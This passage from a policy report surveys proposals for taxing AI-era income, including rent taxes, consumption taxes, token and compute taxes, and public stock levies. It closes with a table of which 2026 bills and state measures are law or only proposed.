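Congress could also make the minimum tax stricter. The hypothetical cloud company in the section on corporate tax owes a minimum of 15 percent on $20 billion, because the rules let it subtract its fast depreciation from its $30 billion profit. If Congress removed that adjustment, the company would owe 15 percent of the full $30 billion, or $1.5 billion more this year. It could credit the extra against regular tax in later years, so much of the added revenue would be temporary.

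Limiting expensing by spreading the deduction for AI equipment over five years would raise about $100 billion in the first year, but in present value the government would gain at most about $15 billion on each year's purchases. Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act would reserve the fastest deductions for data centers that meet environmental and energy-efficiency conditions.

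Tax analysts disagree about whether expensing favors machines over people. In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, a brief for ITEP, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) compare a $500,000 machine with a worker who earns $500,000 over ten years. The machine's buyer deducts the full price at once, even if it repays a loan over the decade, while the employer deducts the wages year by year. In *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu replies for the Tax Foundation that companies can already deduct wages in full, and that expensing gives short-lived equipment the same treatment.

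Muresianu is right about a company that pays cash for a machine, since it deducts the cost when it spends the money, as it does with wages. But a company that borrows deducts the cost before it repays the loan and then deducts the interest too, so Wamhoff and colleagues are right about that case. They also want tighter limits on interest deductions, which would fix the problem more directly than ending expensing. Neither side's comparison includes the payroll tax, which employers owe on workers but not on machines.

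### Taxing only rents

A tax that fell only on economic rent would not affect the decision to build a data center. Under such a tax, companies would deduct the full cost of an investment immediately and could no longer deduct interest. The existing corporate tax is already close to this for equipment bought without borrowing.

Rent is hard to tell from luck. Suppose investors put $10 billion into each of ten AI developers. Nine fail, and the tenth returns $107 billion a year later. The winner's $97 billion profit looks like rent, but the investors as a group have earned only 7 percent, the normal return. A 50 percent tax on the winner's profit alone would take $48.5 billion and leave the group with a loss of $41.5 billion.

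The tax does not lower investors' rate of return if the government shares the losses too. The government would pay half of every developer's costs at the start, or $50 billion, and collect half of the $107 billion. Investors and the government would each earn 7 percent. But the government would be sending cash to AI companies that lose money. The United States instead makes companies carry losses forward without interest. Adding interest would make carrying losses forward worth nearly as much to a company as the cash, but only if the company eventually earned enough profit to use the losses.

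The revenue from a rent tax would depend on competition. The government collects about $416 billion on $1.6 trillion of wages. To collect as much from new rents alone, it would have to tax them at 52 percent if half of the income shifted from wages were rent, or at 35 percent if three-quarters were. If open-weight models and rival developers left only a quarter as rent, even a 100 percent rate would not be enough.

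Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, extend the idea to things that nobody can produce more of, such as land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits and possibly unique datasets, because their owners can't respond to a tax by supplying less. According to Trammell and Patel, less than 5 percent of income goes to natural resources, which in the United States is at most about $1.6 trillion a year. An 11 percent tax on the full $1.6 trillion would replace the lost $175 billion, and a smaller base would need a higher rate. Trammell and Patel also warn that it can be hard to separate the value of land from the value of the buildings on it, and that taxing buildings would discourage construction. House Republicans proposed a corporate tax with full expensing and no net interest deduction in 2016 but dropped it the following year. In the current debate about AI, the rent tax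 is discussed mainly in papers.

### Taxing shareholders more like workers

The investor Vinod Khosla has asked whether Congress should tax capital gains at the same rates as ordinary income. Applied to dividends, this would tax profits more heavily than pay. When corporate tax is included, a top-bracket shareholder's dividend already bears nearly the same total tax as an executive's pay. If the shareholder owed 40.8 percent on the dividend, the two taxes would take $53.23 of each $100 of profit, compared with $40.22 for the executive.

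The larger gap is that owners owe no tax on a gain until they sell. Senator Ron Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax Act would tax the richest Americans' gains on traded shares every year. Owners of assets that are hard to value, such as stakes in private companies, could still wait to pay until they sold, but would pay extra to cancel the benefit of waiting. Other proposals would end the rule that erases the tax on a gain when the owner dies.

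For every $100 of pretax profit a company kept, an annual tax would take about $11.70 more from a top-bracket shareholder than the present system does. Taxable Americans own only 28 percent of listed shares, so the government would gain about $3.30 on average. On $1.6 trillion of extra profit, that comes to roughly $50 billion, less than a third of the lost revenue. Wyden's bill would raise less from these profits because it covers only the richest owners.

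Such a tax could bring in money early, however, because share prices rise when investors expect profits, sometimes years before the profits arrive. A $1 trillion rise in share prices would produce about $67 billion if every taxable owner paid 23.8 percent. A fall of the same size would reverse that revenue. California's budget shows how hard such swings are to manage, even though the state taxes gains only when owners sell.

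Another objection is that courts might reject a tax on gains that owners haven't received in cash. Liscow would instead raise the top income tax rate and the corporate rate and tax gains at death, none of which depends on an untested constitutional theory. Wamhoff and colleagues also treat the corporate tax as a backup.

A more basic objection, found in most economists' standard models, is that a tax on the normal return discourages saving. Korinek and Lockwood show that a consumption tax can raise the same money without that effect. But they add that if a country can't raise its consumption tax far enough, for example because of evasion, some tax on capital income is better than none. A small tax reduces saving only slightly, while the money it moves from rich to poor has a large benefit.

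### Moving from wages to consumption

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, machines do more of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so governments should rely mainly on consumption taxes. In the second, AI systems use much of the output themselves, and consumption taxes also fail.

Their argument begins with a limit on what wage taxes can raise:

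maximum revenue as a share of output = *L* / (1 + *e* × *L*)

*L* is labor's share of income and *e* measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. If *e* is 0.5, taxes on wages can raise at most 43 percent of output when labor receives 55 percent of income, and 26 percent when labor receives 30 percent. Federal, state and local taxes together raise about 25 percent of US GDP. Raising 26 percent from wages alone would require an 87 percent tax rate, so governments would need other sources of revenue long before wage taxes reached that level.

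Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a single consumption tax replacing every tax in the United States would need a rate of about 37.5 percent. A worker with $100 of untaxed pay could then buy $72.73 of goods, the same amount as under a 27.3 percent wage tax with no tax on purchases. If she first invested the $100 for a year at 7 percent, she could buy $77.82 of goods, which is 7 percent more, so the tax wouldn't reduce her return on saving.

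The consumption tax also reaches wealth that people already have. Someone with $1 million of shares could buy 27.3 percent less with them. For this reason, Korinek and Lockwood consider the tax suitable for a world in which wealth matters more than wages. They treat it as equivalent to a wage tax combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth.

Under a consumption tax, retirees who paid income tax on their wages would be taxed again when they spent their savings, which seems unfair to many people. Social Security checks rise with prices, so poorer pensioners would have some protection. Poorer households would still pay a larger share of their income than richer ones, because they spend more of it. Korinek and Lockwood propose sending everyone an equal payment from the revenue, or taxing each household's income minus its savings at rates that rise with spending. They also note that governments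 could tax easily monitored digital services more heavily than goods that people can buy on the black market.

The consumption tax's main weakness is timing, because it raises revenue only when people spend their income. On the assumptions used earlier for VAT, workers spend 90 percent of their income within the year and shareholders spend 40 percent. Moving $1.6 trillion from workers to shareholders would reduce that year's spending by $800 billion, and the 37.5 percent tax would collect about $220 billion less, compared with a loss of $175 billion under the present tax system. If shareholders spent 70 percent, the consumption tax would lose less than $90 billion.

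A country that replaced its corporate tax with a consumption tax would recover much of the lost revenue later, when shareholders spent their income. It would recover little from foreign shareholders, who mostly spend abroad.

Muresianu also recommends a VAT to reduce the deficit and replace part of the income tax. He supports it regardless of AI's effects, because consumption taxes are steadier than income taxes and do less harm to growth. The closest bill is the FairTax, which Republicans have introduced repeatedly since 1999 for reasons unrelated to AI. It would replace federal income and payroll taxes with a 30 percent sales tax.

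### AI companies that reinvest everything

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, an AI system could run a company with few or no employees. If such a company earned $100 billion before investment, spent it all on servers and deducted their full cost, it would have no taxable profit. It would also pay no wages or dividends, and nobody would buy consumer goods with its earnings, so income, payroll, corporate and consumption taxes would raise nothing from it directly.

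Korinek and Lockwood model an economy in which an AI entity owns all the capital and spends some of the output on its own goals, while people's only income is tax revenue. They compare taxing the capital to cutting wood from a tree, because taking more now leaves less to take from later. In the simplest version, the best annual tax on the capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4 percent.

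If $1 trillion of AI capital grew to $1.2 trillion in a year, a 4 percent tax would give people $48 billion and leave $1.152 trillion to reinvest. The rate is higher if people value steady living standards more than the simplest version assumes, and with growth this fast it is about 11 percent under Korinek and Lockwood's alternative assumptions. That rate would give people $127 billion in the first year, but after about 14 years the 4 percent tax would give them more each year because the capital would have grown faster.

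This would be a tax on resources instead of profits, so expensing wouldn't reduce it. Imposing it now would be a mistake on Korinek and Lockwood's own reasoning, since it would discourage the investment that makes people richer in the first stage. Muresianu dismisses policy built for such scenarios as science fiction. Korinek and Lockwood's reply is modest. They want governments to build the administrative skills to impose such a tax and to avoid promises that would rule it out. (Korinek holds an unpaid advisory position at Anthropic, which had no say in the work.)

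### Tokens, computing power and robots

AI companies measure use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A token tax would add a charge per token or a percentage of the price. A compute tax would fall on the chips or the data center, and a robot tax would fall on owning or running a robot.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI that households use but not AI that businesses use. A tax on business use builds up at each stage of production, and it can also lead a company to produce at a higher cost than necessary. Suppose staff can do one step of an insurance claim for $5 and AI can do it for $4.70. A 10 percent token tax raises the AI's price to $5.17, so the insurer keeps its staff. The government collects no token tax, and the step costs 30 cents more than it needed to.

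When replacing a worker with AI saves a business a lot of money, a tax can raise revenue without changing the business's decision. In the earlier example of a country that buys AI from abroad, a €30,000 service replaced a clerk whose pay brought in €17,500 of labor taxes. A tax of about 58 percent on the service would replace all of that revenue. The service would then cost €47,500, still less than the clerk's €50,000. But if competition cut the price of the service to €3,000, the same tax would raise only €1,750.

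The main finding of *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) is that the base of a token tax shrinks over time. In the paper's model, production needs physical machines and instructions for them, which can come from people or AI. Once AI can supply all the instructions and keeps improving, instructions become plentiful, while computers and robots become scarce. The owners of computers and robots eventually receive nearly all income, which leaves a token tax with almost nothing to tax. The tax may still reduce inequality at first, because a few companies own the leading AI systems.

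Growiec and colleagues therefore prefer taxing capital and sharing the revenue equally, or giving everyone a share of the capital itself. Consumption taxes also reduce inequality in their model, but less. This doesn't necessarily contradict Korinek and Lockwood, because the two papers measure different things. Growiec and colleagues compare inequality and leave people's saving behavior largely unspecified, so their results omit most of the damage that capital taxes might do to growth. They also assume that incomes roughly follow what each input contributes to production. If AI developers instead kept a lasting monopoly, a token tax could raise more revenue.

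In an earlier paper, *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), the same three economists found a case for taxing AI itself when office workers fall behind manual workers and start to consider manual jobs. Korinek and Lockwood describe work by Korinek and Stiglitz, who argue that a robot tax could push inventors toward tools that help workers. That effect disappears once machines have made most labor nearly worthless.

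Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favor an automation tax that would charge companies for the sales their layoffs cost other firms. In the earlier example with ten companies, the tax would be $36,000 per layoff. It would stop layoffs that save a company less than $40,000, but not the one that saves $60,000.

The practical objection to all these taxes is that they would be hard to administer. Wamhoff and colleagues point out that each developer defines its own tokens, so the same question can produce different counts on ChatGPT and Claude. A company could cut its token tax by changing how it counts. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids that problem but is hard to apply to free services. A layoff tax would have to distinguish layoffs caused by AI from those caused by recessions or outsourcing, and it wouldn't apply to a new company that never hired anyone.

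Compute is easier to observe. A 10 percent tax on nearly $600 billion of AI spending would raise up to $60 billion, or about $47 billion after companies deducted it from their taxable profits, provided the tax didn't lead them to build elsewhere. Electricity is easier still because utilities already meter it, but data centers drawing 50 gigawatts around the clock would owe only $4.8 billion a year at Virginia's rate. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, see such taxes partly as a way to make data centers pay for the costs they impose on their neighbors. The taxes are much better suited to that than to replacing payroll taxes. Officials would still have to decide how much of a data center's electricity is for AI and how much is for ordinary search or storage.

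### Public shareholdings

Governments could also own part of the companies. Sanders introduced a bill in July 2026 that would impose a one-time tax requiring the largest AI companies to give 50 percent of their stock to a public fund. An independent board would run the fund and pay 5 percent of its value to the public each year. Wamhoff and colleagues cite estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and that the first payment would be about $1,000 per American.

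The payments would come to $350 billion a year, about as much as the federal corporate tax raised in fiscal 2026. They would go to households, not the budget, unless Congress chose otherwise. Many technology companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund would have to sell shares or use its votes to demand cash.

Existing shareholders would lose half of their claim on each company. If the owners resembled those of listed US companies, foreigners would bear about $2.2 trillion of the $7 trillion and retirement accounts about $2.4 trillion. Private AI companies have few foreign shareholders or retirement accounts among their owners, so their founders and venture investors would bear more. Workers with pension savings in index funds would fund part of their own $1,000 from those savings.

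Public ownership would recover some of the revenue that a profit tax loses when companies move profits to low-tax countries, because the tax they save goes to their shareholders, including the public fund. Dynan and colleagues add that a future Congress could cut a tax rate more easily than it could give away shares that voters see as theirs.

Korinek and Lockwood value a fund as insurance, because it would earn most when AI succeeds and wages fall. In the test case, if the public owned 11 percent of the capital receiving the extra $1.6 trillion in income, it would get about $175 billion. But if the government bought shares at market prices, it would pay for the profits that investors already expect from AI, so the fund would do unusually well only if AI beat those expectations. Buying shares with borrowed money would also expose taxpayers to losses in a crash.

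A levy in stock lets the government acquire shares without paying the market price, but it can frighten future investors, who might expect Congress to take half of the next AI company as well. Korinek and Lockwood accept that an unexpected levy on existing capital causes no distortion in theory, but they consider it impractical for this reason. Supporters can answer that a smaller levy on all large companies would look less like confiscation. Dynan and colleagues cite such a plan by Garman, which also avoids having to define an AI company.

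Ownership raises problems that taxes don't. Sanders wants the public to have a say in how AI companies behave, while others fear that politicians would use the shareholder votes to help friends or favored industries. Individual accounts would reduce that danger, but people could sell their shares and end up with nothing. Growiec and colleagues conclude that the shares should not be transferable.

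### Changing the tax on wages

Some proposals would cut wage taxes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Khosla have called for drastic tax cuts for workers, according to Fortune. Dynan and colleagues estimate that ending payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing people by roughly 15 percent. It would also eliminate a third of federal revenue, ten times the loss in the test case, and weaken the idea that workers earn their Social Security benefits.

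A more progressive wage tax would still tax wages but collect more from the people who gain from AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a tax on workers whose skills complement AI, with the revenue going to the workers it replaces. The necessary rate depends on the size of the two groups. If 100 people each lose $10,000 of pay, restoring their incomes takes $1 million. A 5 percent tax on 200 winners who earn $100,000 each would raise that amount, but with only 100 winners the rate would have to be 10 percent. Rates would also have to change as AI became more productive.

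A steeper tax scale works if AI raises pay at the top. If AI instead replaces lawyers and software developers, as the RAND researchers expect, a steeper scale would make the government more dependent on tax from jobs that are about to disappear. *AI, Automation and Taxation* (Bastani and Waldenström, 2024) examines wage-tax progressivity and capital taxes together. A government that doesn't know which workers AI will replace has reason to consider them together too.

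### The case for leaving the tax base alone

Long advises against changing the tax base on the assumption that wages will decline, because ITIF expects labor's share of income to remain stable. Muresianu points out that labor's share of net income has stayed near 70 percent since 1940. He compares a tax on AI to a tax on railroads in the 19th century. Michel warns that very high tax rates would send AI development abroad.

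Muresianu's 70 percent figure is much higher and steadier than the measures that reached record lows in 2026 because it excludes depreciation and taxes on production. As the section on wages and profits showed, Long's case holds better for revenue in dollars than for revenue as a share of GDP. Besides a VAT, Muresianu wants a larger deduction for training workers and changes to unemployment insurance, which makes employers cautious about hiring because it charges them more after layoffs.

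Dynan and colleagues favor policies that would make sense under several possible futures. Limiting interest deductions and ending the tax break for capital gains at death do well by that standard, because there is a case for both even without AI. A token tax designed to replace payroll taxes does badly, because it would raise little revenue if AI falls short of expectations or becomes cheap.

### What is law and what is only proposed

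None of the federal measures had become law by December 2026.

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Virginia's tax on data center electricity | Law, in force from July 2026 to June 2028 |
| Limits or conditions on data center incentives in Ohio and Utah | State action under way in 2026 |
| Sanders: 50 percent stock levy on large AI companies | Senate bill |
| Wyden: annual tax on the richest Americans' gains | Senate bill |
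| Whitehouse and Sanders: higher tax on offshore profits | Senate bills |
| Warner: conditions on data center deductions | Senate bill |
| Senator Elizabeth Warren: fee on data center electricity | Proposal |
| Senator Mark Kelly: AI Horizon Fund paid for by technology companies | Policy plan, with no specific tax chosen |
| Federal token, compute and robot taxes, a VAT to replace wage taxes, a tax on self-run AI companies | Papers |

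Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass tax changes with a simple majority in the Senate through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other AI laws need 60 votes. The president still has to sign them. Michel reports in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* (2026) that President Trump wants AI companies to give "something back to the public" and that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, is open to a tax. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.
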